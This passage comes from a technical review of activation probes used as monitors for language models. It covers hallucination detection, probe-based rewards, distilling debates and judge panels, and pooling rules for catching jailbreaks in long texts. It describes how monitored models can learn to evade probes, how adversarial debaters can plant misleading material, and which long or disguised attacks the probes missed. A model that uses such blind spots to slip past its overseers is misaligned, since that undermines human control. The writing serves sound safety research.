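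They also kept the activations from all 32 layers for up to 96 tokens of each answer. This let them compare five students that combine the same activations in different ways. The table gives results on 5,000 answers held back for testing.

| Student | How it combines activations | AUROC | Milliseconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeMLP | Averages all layers and tokens | 0.744 | 1.3 |
| LayerWiseMLP | Averages tokens, then scores each layer separately | 0.807 | 1.6 |
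| CrossLayerAttentionTransformerV2 | Combines layers at each token, then combines tokens | 0.829 | 4.8 |
| CrossLayerTransformer | Compares every layer and token with every other | 0.849 | 6.7 |
| HierarchicalTransformer | Combines tokens within each layer, then combines layers | 0.858 | 3.6 |

Averaging everything loses much information, and even the slowest student adds little time to the 4.3 seconds Llama 2 took to write an answer. Salehmohamed and colleagues also tested simple measures of similarity between the answer and the reference answer, which scored 0.41 to 0.42. A score that far below 0.5 usually means the measure ranks answers in reverse, and flipping these measures would give 0.58 to 0.59. The probes would still score well above them, but by a smaller margin than in the published comparison.

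The automatic labels are enough to show that Llama 2's activations predict the verdict of a judge that has read the passage, but not that the verdicts are right. The test labels came from the same automatic process as the training labels, and Mistral 7B is no larger than the model it was grading. If Mistral regularly marks answers as supported when they go a little beyond the passage, a probe that does the same will score well. The two labelling methods disagreed mostly about such answers, which were close to the reference answer but not fully supported. An answer supported by the passage can also be false, and a correct answer that Llama 2 recalled from training would count as a hallucination if the passage didn't contain it.

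When the labels come from an answer key, they don't depend on a judge's accuracy. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) used an answer key to train linear probes on questions about company filings. The model was given the relevant excerpt and had to calculate something such as a percentage change. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question. When all eight agreed with the original, the answer was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time on the larger question set, depending on the model. A check that looks for disagreement between samples misses these confident errors. Among the unanimous answers, the probes separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77. The best alternative, based on token probabilities or on asking the model whether its answer was true, reached 0.55 to 0.63.

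The probes' advantage was largest for sign errors and for answers in which the model picked the right figures but applied the wrong operation. So activations can expose some confident errors when the prompt contains everything needed to spot them. The result is more modest than it looks, because in a pilot on all answers, confident or not, a probe on an untrained network with random parameters reached 0.625 by using surface features of the text. Moving a probe from one set of financial questions to the other also lowered its score by 0.07 to 0.16.

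Having the evidence in the prompt doesn't always help. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports results on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. Linear probes on Mistral 7B's activations detected unsupported tokens within an answer with an AUROC of only 0.543 to 0.574, while a method that did not use activations reached 0.770 to 0.833. The passage-based probes may have done so much better because they judged whole answers, which lets a probe pool weak signals from many tokens.

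### Searching the web for invented details

Long answers mix true and false statements, so a single label for the whole answer isn't much use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, labelled individual names, dates, citations and other entities. They asked five models for detailed answers on subjects such as court cases, famous people and biology. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for evidence on each, and marked each entity supported, not supported, or lacking enough information. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two verdicts as hallucinations.

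One of the answers was about *Riley v. California*, a Supreme Court case on police searches of mobile phones. Llama 3.1 8B dated the shooting behind the case to April 13, 2010, but Claude found that it happened on August 2, 2009. The answer also said Riley's phone was a BlackBerry Curve 8330. Claude found sources that mentioned a phone but not the model, so this claim was unsupported rather than contradicted.

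Each token takes the label of the entity it belongs to, so a probe can learn to score an answer as the model writes it. Labelling whole claims would make this harder, because a checker usually has to restate a claim before verifying it, and the restated claim no longer matches particular tokens. Obeso and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on about 25,000 answers. One was a linear probe near the end of the network. The other, a LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's earlier layers, which can change what the model writes unless training penalises such changes.

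They compared both with semantic entropy, which they adapted to long answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tested.

| Test questions | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
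| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Probes trained to predict semantic entropy usually perform worse than semantic entropy itself, whereas these probes easily beat it. The main difference is the labels. On long answers, the methods are scored on predicting whether Claude's search found support for an entity. The probes were trained on thousands of such verdicts, while semantic entropy uses none. The MATH results are more reassuring, because those problems contain no entities to look up and the probes weren't trained on them. But for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy slightly beat the linear probe on MATH, 0.852 to 0.845.

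The labels from Claude's searches contained errors. A human annotator who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If 200 of 1,000 entities were wrong, a search with those rates would flag 161 of them and 126 of the 800 correct ones, so about 44% of its flags would be mistaken. Random mistakes can average out in training, but if the search regularly fails to find sources for true but obscure facts, the probe will learn to flag those as well.

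The best probes found roughly 70% of the hallucinated entities in long answers, with a false-positive rate of 10%. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model and having it decline to answer whenever the probe's score for a token passed a threshold. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also lost about half of the correct answers, and they concluded that the method was not ready for production.

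Their labels have proved reusable, as expected, because they are about the world. A probe on Mistral Small 24B did almost as well when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's labelled answers as when trained on Mistral's own, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes new probes for Qwen2.5 7B trained on the published search labels. Labelling only short answers also saves money, but it works less well. Probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

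### Probes as rewards

A distilled search can also help train a model. Reinforcement learning makes a model's higher-scoring attempts at a task more likely. It requires scoring millions of attempts, which is expensive if each one needs a web search. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to do the scoring. They all work at Goodfire, which develops techniques for reading and shaping models' internal states and so has a commercial interest in the method's success.

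Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked about 5 million entities in answers by Gemma 3 12B and found 23% of them unsupported. The researchers used these verdicts to train one probe to locate entities and another to estimate whether each was a hallucination. When the second probe flags an entity, Gemma receives a separate prompt to maintain, correct or retract the claim. Two further probes, trained on Gemini's grades for about 660,000 earlier attempts, score the corrections and retractions, and those scores make up the main part of the reward. The probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, because a model trained against a probe's score can learn to evade the probe.

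Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. Each step had 32,768 attempts, so Gemini would have cost about 3.5 cents per attempt, roughly ninety times the probes' 0.04 cents. Goodfire's web summary, *Features as Rewards*, gives a lower figure for the probes of about $2,500 for 360 steps.

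These comparisons leave out the cost of the labels. Gemini checked entities in batches of ten, going through each batch twice, for a total of about a million searches. It also graded the 660,000 attempts. If each search and each grade cost 3.5 cents, the labels cost about $58,000. By this rough estimate, the method was five to six times cheaper than Gemini for this training run. The saving would approach the ninetyfold figure only if the company reused the same probes for many runs.

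The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from repairing the flagged errors. Adding the same monitoring and inserted corrections to the original model, without reinforcement learning, reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

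The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. In use, when it ran on the trained model's activations and on entities that another probe had located, it caught only 56% of hallucinations. The system fixed 22% of the errors it caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Out of every 100 hallucinations, it fixed about 12, properly retracted 20, mishandled 24 and missed 44.

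Training also made Gemma too willing to abandon true claims. Before training, it maintained 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probe wrongly flagged, but afterwards it maintained almost none. This is unsurprising, since maintaining a claim earned no reward even if the claim was true. The 58% figure does subtract this damage, which affected about one claim per answer. In about 3% of answers, a bad correction derailed everything after it. In one answer, Gemma kept discussing a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, while repeatedly retracting what it had said on the grounds that it had never heard of the case.

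Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the evaluation could miss any systematic errors in the labels, although the researchers also checked samples by hand. A separate comparison is better evidence for the probes. The researchers generated 256 attempts at each repair and used either the probes or Gemma's written grades of its own attempts to choose one. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about repair quality that its written grades did not.

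### Uncertainty without the missing fact

Detecting a false date doesn't supply the right one. When Prasad and colleagues told the original Gemma that a grader had flagged one of its claims, only 14.7% of its attempted corrections succeeded, while 69% of its retractions did. Training and picking the best of several attempts can bring out facts that a model already has in its parameters. If the model never learned the fact, a probe can only flag the claim, and someone has to look up the answer.

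How well detectors catch an error also depends on why the model is wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) blocked the model's attention to the subject of a question and divided its errors by how much the prediction changed. When it changed little, the model was making little use of anything it had learned about the subject. Detectors caught these errors well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for Llama 3 8B. A large change meant that the model was relying on a strong but misleading association, as when it places Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, a city that many texts mention alongside him. The same detectors scored 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors. Cheang and colleagues concluded that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether what it recalls is true.

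If they are right, a probe trained on search verdicts works largely because unsupported claims tend to occur where the model has little stored knowledge. How well it works then depends on what people ask about. For the least-known subjects in the study, 94% of Llama's answers were errors without a strong association behind them, and 1% were errors with one. For the best-known subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%, so misleading associations accounted for nearly a third of the mistakes. A probe will therefore look better on a test set full of obscure people than on questions about famous ones.

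A lack of stored knowledge can also cause false alarms when a probe on one model checks another model's answers. Obeso and colleagues found that all their probes did worse on text from larger models. They suggest that larger models state true facts that the smaller model behind the probe never learned, so those facts look invented.

A probe cannot detect that a fact has changed since the model was trained. Suppose a model correctly names a company's chief executive, who resigns the next day. Given the same question and answer, the model's activations will be the same before and after the resignation, so the probe's score will be too, even though a web search would now show that the answer is wrong.

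## Learning from debates and panels of models

A monitor that learns from one judge also learns that judge's mistakes. Consulting several models can help if they don't all make the same mistakes. In a panel vote, each model reads the question and answer and gives its verdict independently, and the majority decides. A debate also starts with independent verdicts, but the models then read one another's reasoning and answer again, for a fixed number of rounds or until they all agree.

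A panel of three needs three model calls. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, had three small models judge an answer and then debate it for up to five more rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. The longest debate therefore takes:

3 + (3 × 5) = 18 calls

The later calls are also longer. Suppose the question and answer take up 300 tokens and each reply takes 200. An opening call processes 500 tokens, so the three calls in the vote process 1,500. Each later call also includes the three latest replies as input, which brings it to 1,100 tokens, and fifteen such calls add 16,500. The full debate processes 18,000 tokens, twelve times as many as the vote.

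Some debates have fixed sides and a separate judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this form in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise models that know more than the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested it on reading comprehension in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Two debaters read a short story and defended opposing answers to a question about it. Each made an opening argument and one follow-up, and the judge could read only the passages of the story that they quoted. Each debate takes five model calls, four for the arguments and one for the ruling.

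### Verdicts, votes and spread

A developer can train a monitor on the final verdict, the share of votes, or the whole spread of the judges' opinions. For example, three judges might each estimate the chance that an answer is bad and vote to reject it if their estimate is above 0.5.

| Answer | Judges' estimates | Verdict | Share voting to reject | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | reject | 1 | 0.95 |
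| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 | reject | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | reject | 1 | 0.67 |

The verdict is the same for all three answers, but one judge is confident that answer B is fine, which is a good reason to have someone look at it again. A monitor trained on verdicts gets the label 1 for both A and B, so it learns to score them alike. Vote shares give it 1 and 0.67. The usual training loss accepts fractions, so this needs no new method:

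loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Here *q* is the label and *p* is the probe's score. The loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For answer B, a score of 0.95 gives a loss of 1.03, and a score of 0.67 gives 0.64.

Judges often disagree systematically, which makes verdict labels more harmful than they would be if the disagreement were random. Random noise would largely average out in training, as it does with semantic entropy labels. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a panel and attributed their disagreements to differences in strictness. Gemini was the strictest and differed from Claude on 22.1% of judgments. If the other two judges always outvote a strict one on some kind of answer, every answer of that kind is labeled "accept", and averaging over more of them won't recover the dissent.

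A 3-0 vote also deserves less trust than three independent confirmations. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), language models predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something such as a web page. Each judge voted 16 times on every test, and the correlation between its votes, ρ, was 0.34 to 0.51. The effective number of independent votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so the 16 votes counted as only about two or three, and three votes with a correlation of 0.5 would count as 1.5. Switching to a different model or prompt helped little. Two such judges agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the real outcomes.

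Vote shares give A and C the same label, although the judges' estimates are much less confident for C. Averaging the estimates separates A from C but not B from C. The monitor must also learn the spread of the estimates to tell all three apart.

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales developed a way to do this in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019). An ensemble is a group of networks that perform the same task, and ordinary distillation trains a student to match their average prediction. Their method instead trains the student to predict a distribution over the members' predictions, which preserves both the average and the amount of disagreement. With two possible verdicts, the student would output two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, that define a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and for a given mean it gets narrower as *a* + *b* grows. Training adjusts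 *a* and *b* to make the judges' actual estimates probable. For C, the student should learn a mean of 0.67 and a large *a* + *b*, and for B the same mean and a small *a* + *b*. Three estimates are too few to show the spread reliably for any one answer, but the student can pool what it learns from many similar answers.

There is some evidence that it is useful to record more than a debate's final vote. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds, including the opening one, and give a probability for every option. Of the questions on which the models disagreed at first, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. In total, 586 debates ended this way, and in 81.9% of them the averaged probabilities still left more than one option plausible, by a standard set to include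 the right answer 95% of the time. A developer who stores only the final vote would label all of these debates as settled. Storing every round's votes and probabilities takes almost no extra resources once the debate has run.

### What debate adds to a vote

If debate rarely improves on the opening vote, it adds little to distil, and the developer can stop after three calls. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting, using five copies of one model on seven sets of questions. It tested three kinds of debate, each at three lengths. The table shows average accuracy.

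| Model | Answering alone | Best debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.721 | 0.738 | 0.769 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.620 | 0.699 | 0.724 |

Voting's lead for Qwen comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and the debate setup that did best overall was right 76% of the time. Without arithmetic, Qwen averages 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with that debate setup, while for Llama voting still leads by about 2 points. The results are good evidence that debate added nothing to voting for these models, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

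Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief is a running tally. Suppose the tally is 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. It then sees five answers, including its own, from agents with the same belief. On average three are right, which brings the tally to 6 to 4, still 60%. A single debate may move the belief toward or away from the right answer, but the expected belief stays the same, a property that makes the process a martingale.

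The weakness of this model is that its agents only count answers, whereas debate is supposed to make them weigh arguments. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy did stay nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. But when Choi and colleagues changed the debate so that an agent never abandoned a right answer, accuracy for Qwen rose as high as 0.836, so agents in the ordinary debates were evidently finding right answers and then abandoning them.

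Other studies also find losses alongside the gains. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025) compared debate with a single model on six sets of questions. Debate corrected 4.9% to 19.1% of all answers but changed 3.4% to 14.0% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 1.5 to 5.3 points using roughly four to six times as many tokens. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports more favourable results on logic puzzles, where debate consistently raised the group's accuracy. The best predictors of success were the agents' initial accuracy and team size. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found larger gains where more of the initial proposals included a correct answer that the group could still adopt, which could reconcile these results.

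For oversight, the most relevant question is whether debate makes models better judges, and Laddha and colleagues found that it didn't. Their best single judge, Phi-4, was right on 89.55% of 64,824 judgments and their best panel of three on 89.61%, a difference well within chance. The best debate, between three copies of Qwen3 4B, reached 87.04%, 0.77 points below the same model judging alone. However, these judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a student's answer matched it, which left little to argue about. Debate may do better when a judge has to find the flaw without being given the correct answer.

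### What researchers have distilled so far

No published study appears to have trained a probe on the verdicts of debates or the votes of a panel of different models. PINOSE comes close, since its labels are majority votes over many reviews, but all the votes came from one model. Researchers have instead used debates to retrain whole language models, which then write better answers. These retrained models aren't monitors, and their better answers don't show that a small classifier could predict a debate's verdict from activations.

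Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, had five copies of a large model, such as Qwen3 32B, debate problems in mathematics and medicine. They kept the reasoning that reached the known right answer, and favoured cases where an agent corrected itself after criticism. They then trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in three ways: on the reasoning, on several different solutions to each problem, and by reinforcement learning with a separate model that scored each step. The third method gave the most consistent gains.

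Accuracy rose by 4.8% on average. The typical gain was 4% to 6% on familiar kinds of problem and 1% to 3% on unfamiliar ones. Debates with more than five agents gave the smallest student no further benefit and sometimes made it worse, which suggests that a probe may also struggle to learn the same material. Some of the gain did not require a debate. On a set of school mathematics problems, training a model on its own attempts added 0.99%, compared with 1.62% from training on debates.

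Unlike Luo and colleagues, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) did not need an answer key in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. Three copies of a small model answered a question, then revised their answers after reading one another's. The researchers treated reasoning that led to the majority's answer as good and the rest as bad. After training, Llama 3.1 8B answering alone scored 46.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, up from 22.9%. The initial score was probably low partly because answers were limited to 256 tokens, but the researchers report that the gains persisted without this limit.

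That result came from a method that trains on pairs, each with one majority answer and one minority answer to the same question. A 3-0 vote has no minority answer and produces no pairs, so all of the training signal came from split votes. Training the model only to imitate the majority was less effective here. It left the score on MATH almost unchanged, at 23.2%, and lowered accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 57.9% to 42.1%.

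The closest thing to a distilled monitor is the text classifier in *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026). GPT-5-mini wrote example conversations that obeyed or broke a company's policy, each with its intended label. An advocate then argued for the label before two judges for up to two rounds. If both judges accepted it, the example joined the training set. Otherwise, the generator revised or dropped the example. Mazza and Levi fine-tuned small language models on 1,000 such examples per policy. On test cases labelled by people, accuracy was 0.85 with the debate and 0.58 without any checking.

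Most of that gain may come from having the examples checked at all. The study didn't test two judges voting without an advocate, so it can't show how much the arguing contributed. Requiring both judges to agree also removes every split vote from the training data, so the classifier never learns which cases divide the judges.

Training on debates can have side effects that don't show up in average scores. In *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (September 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues had two copies of Gemma 4 31B debate questions about stories, then trained three smaller models on the transcripts. For each story, they held back a second, "hidden" question on a different point. In some debates, one side argued for the right answer to the first question while slipping in material meant to mislead a reader about the hidden one.

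After OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trained on these adversarial transcripts, its accuracy rose from 53.6% to 80.6% on the first kind of question and from 63.1% to 64.0% on the hidden questions. The auditors then reworded each hidden question in many ways and compared the probability of the right answer before and after training. They counted a hidden question as a failure if, under any wording, that probability fell too far relative to the gain on the first question. They found failures on 103 of the 222 hidden questions, compared with 90 after training on honest transcripts.

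Taken alone, a gap of 13 questions could be chance, but it went in the same direction for all three models. The 90 failures after honest debates are at least as worrying, but the search looks for the worst wording of each question, so it would probably find some failures after any fine-tuning. When the search finds no failures, the auditors test new wordings drawn at random. If 59 in a row pass, they can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such wordings are safe, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

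A probe would avoid this problem because it leaves the monitored model unchanged and, if trained only on verdicts, never processes the transcripts. An adversarial debater could then influence the probe only by changing the verdict, which would corrupt the label.

### Could a probe predict a debate?

Sampling measures how the monitored model behaves, so the model's activations plausibly contain the result. A debate's verdict, however, depends on arguments that no model has written when the probe reads those activations. A debater may need thousands of tokens of reasoning to find the flaw in a proof, or may use a fact that the monitored model never learned. A linear probe would have to predict the verdict from a single weighted sum of the activations. Two debates about the same answer can also end differently by chance, which further limits how accurately a probe can predict the verdict.

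On the other hand, the monitored model may already represent the weak point of its answer. If its internal state reflects uncertainty about one step in a calculation, and opponents usually attack that step, a probe could predict the outcome without anticipating the argument. In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) found a similar signal in models judging whether statements were true, although no models debated each other in the study. They converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the words "True" and "False". Strong disagreement in the middle layers was the best predictor that the final judgment would be wrong.

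*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) comes closer to predicting an event before it happens. Model judges comparing two answers sometimes change their preference when the answers swap places. Linear probes on activations from before the verdict predicted these reversals in all four judges tested. But a reversal, like semantic entropy, involves only one model, while a debate also depends on the other models taking part.

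To settle the matter, a developer could collect 5,000 answers, have three other models vote on each, and then run the full debate. The useful cases are those in which the debate overturned the opening vote, because a probe could predict the other outcomes just by predicting the vote. If debate overturned 10% of the votes, there would be 500 such cases. The developer would train separate probes on the monitored model's activations at the end of its answer, after it had read one round of arguments, and after it had read them all. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a similar design for AI agents, with probes after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. It also never splits runs of the same task between training and test data, and it checks the probes against shuffled labels.

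The experiment should compare answers with the same opening vote, and the probes should have to outperform a classifier that reads only the text. Each debate should also be run several times to measure how predictable its outcome is. Suppose half the answers have an 80% chance of being overturned and half have a 20% chance. A probe that perfectly separated the two groups would still have an AUROC of only 0.80 against the result of a single debate. If the probe at the end of the answer came close to that maximum, the monitored model must already represent most of what the debate would bring out. If its AUROC stayed near 0.5 and the later probes did well, the deciding information would be in the arguments, and a developer would have to run the debate to get it.

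## How the monitor reads activations and is trained

Whichever check supplies the labels, the developer has to design a classifier that turns many activations into one score. A 100-token answer from a 32-layer model has 3,200 activations but usually only one label. The developer has to choose which layers and tokens to use, how to combine their scores, and which loss to minimise.

### Choosing layers and tokens

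The middle of the network is a common starting point, and Kramár and colleagues took the activations for their Gemini probes from there. But the best position differs between models. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each layer at each of six token positions, the first three and last three in an answer. On questions about films, Mistral 7B's errors were easiest to detect at the first token in layer 14. Using that position for Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5 7B gave an AUROC about 0.07 below that of the best probe for each model. Llama's signal was strongest in the middle layers, and Qwen's was strongest in the last layers.

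A developer can search each model for the best position to read, or use every position. Bar-Shalom and colleagues treat the grid of layers and tokens like an image, with each activation as a pixel. Their monitor, ACT-ViT, shrinks the grid, converts it to a common format with a linear map specific to the monitored model, and passes it to a small image-processing network. It beat ordinary probes across 15 combinations of model and question set. For a new model, the developer needs to train only a new linear map. However, the method needs enough memory to hold every layer's activations.

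A simpler way to use every layer is to join all the layers' activations at a token into one long vector and fit a linear probe to it, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. With 46 layers, this takes only about 377,000 operations per token. They tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that people had written to extract information about chemical, biological and similar weapons from Claude. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and more succeeded with every smaller set of layers.

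### Combining the token scores

A probe that scores every token needs a pooling rule to turn those scores into one. Write h_j for the activation at token j of a text with n tokens, and s_j = w·h_j for its score. Mean pooling takes the plain average:

f = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

An exponential moving average keeps a running score that gives more weight to recent tokens, and the monitor reports the highest value it reaches:

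E_j = α s_j + (1 − α) E_(j−1), with E₀ = 0, and f = max over j of E_j

Kramár and colleagues used α = 0.5, which gives the current token half the weight, the previous token a quarter, and the four most recent tokens, including the current one, 94% in total.

In attention pooling, the probe learns how much each token should count. It first passes each activation through a small network to get a shorter vector y_j. One learned vector, q, then sets the token's weight and another, v, sets its score:

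f = Σ_j exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

A probe can have several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and add up their results. MultiMax drops the weights and takes the highest-scoring token for each head k:

f = Σ_k max over j of (v_k·y_j)

The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of neighbouring tokens, ten in this case, and takes the highest average:

m_t = (s_(t−9) + … + s_t) / 10, and f = max over t of m_t

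To compare the rules, suppose a request for malware takes up 20 tokens that each score +4, while harmless tokens score −2. For attention pooling, suppose high-scoring tokens get a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and the rest get a weight of 1. A result above 0 means the probe rates the text as more likely harmful than not. The last column is for a harmless text in which one token, perhaps the word "exploit" in a code comment, scores +6.

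| Pooling rule | 20 harmful tokens in 40 | 20 harmful tokens in 10,000 | One stray token in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Attention (one head) | 3.96 | −0.62 | −1.88 |
| Exponential moving average | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Maximum (MultiMax, one head) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.00 | 4.00 | −1.20 |

The mean for the long harmful text is (20 × 4 − 9,980 × 2) / 10,000, which is only 0.01 above the score of a text with nothing harmful in it. Attention pooling works on longer texts than the mean does, because it gives the 20 harmful tokens as much weight as about 3,000 harmless ones. But its score also becomes negative once there are more than about 6,000 harmless tokens.

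The maximum score finds the passage in a text of any length, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million gets a stray high score, independently of the others, a text of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one. Rolling means reduce this risk by requiring several high scores close together. Kramár and colleagues use a version with attention weights inside each window, which weakens that protection somewhat. With the weights in the example, the stray token would raise its window's average to 5.5.

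### Training a monitor that scores every token

A monitor that can interrupt the model needs a score at every token, but the oversight check usually labels the finished exchange. Obeso and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling individual names and dates, but harmfulness is harder to label at that level. Giving every token the label of its exchange makes the training labels inconsistent. Suppose two conversations open with the same innocent chemistry question, and the user goes on to ask about nerve gas in only one of them. The opening tokens have identical activations in both conversations but are labelled 1 in one and 0 in the other. The ordinary loss is therefore lowest when the probe gives the harmless opening a score of 0.5.

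Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to fix this. They first average the probe's raw total, z_t = w·h_t + b, over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't produce a high score:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

They then weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently considers it:

loss = Σ_t g_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where g_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_u exp(z̄_u / τ)

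BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual training loss, y is the label of the exchange, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. When τ is very large, all positions get about the same weight, and when τ is near 0, nearly all the weight goes to the position with the highest score. They used τ = 1.

A harmful exchange might have 100 positions, with an averaged total of −4 at the 90 positions in its harmless opening and +3 at the other 10. A plain average of the losses is 3.62, nearly all of it from the opening, so training would push the opening's scores up. With the weights, the loss is 0.08, so training would change the scores little. A harmless exchange might have 99 positions at −4 and one false alarm at +3. The plain average is then only 0.05, but the weighted loss is 2.80. This heavy penalty suits a monitor that acts during generation, because a single false alarm is enough to cut off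 a good answer.

Weighting by the absolute value of the total would not work, because it would give the most weight to positions where the probe predicts with high confidence that nothing harmful has appeared yet, and would penalise those correct predictions.

In live use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with an exponential moving average, so the service stores one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. Both changes to the training made the probe more robust to attacks, and combining them worked best. Labels that kept the confidence of a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 gave about the same results as plain 0s and 1s. Using more than about a quarter of the training data did not help.

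The finished probe almost matched a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 at stopping jailbreaks, with both set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The test may overstate how well both monitors work, because an attack counted as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point.

### What happened to the Gemini probes on long texts

The January 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues tested how well most of these pooling rules recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained their probes on short prompts because the activations of texts with up to a million tokens did not fit in their processors' memory. Only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. For the long tests, they padded prompts with whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The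 harmful request came at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last repository.

The overall error in the table combines nine test sets and weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A probe can therefore miss nearly every long attack and still have a fairly low overall error.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
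|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Trained with attention, used with maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| MultiMax in training and use | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Attention, trained on long texts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
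| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The results follow the pattern of the worked example. Averages missed the attacks and simple maxima raised false alarms, while rolling means kept both misses and false alarms low. The moving average also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Its memory of about four tokens seems too short to filter out stray scores.

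AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from the attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap to the best possible probe. Both designs that Kramár and colleagues tested take maxima much as MultiMax does, although the starting design did not. The final design and the rolling-means probe were statistically tied.

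The two attention probes have the same architecture, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence on training data. Adding long texts to training cut the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to 1.3%. It also reduced misses on some other unfamiliar inputs, from 35.9% to 29.3% for multi-turn attacks and from 43.4% to 35.5% for attacks that Gemini had disguised as stories. But it made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling-means probe achieved most of the improvement on long texts without any long training data, though it missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks. Better pooling can therefore substitute fairly well for long training texts, but not for variety in the attacks.

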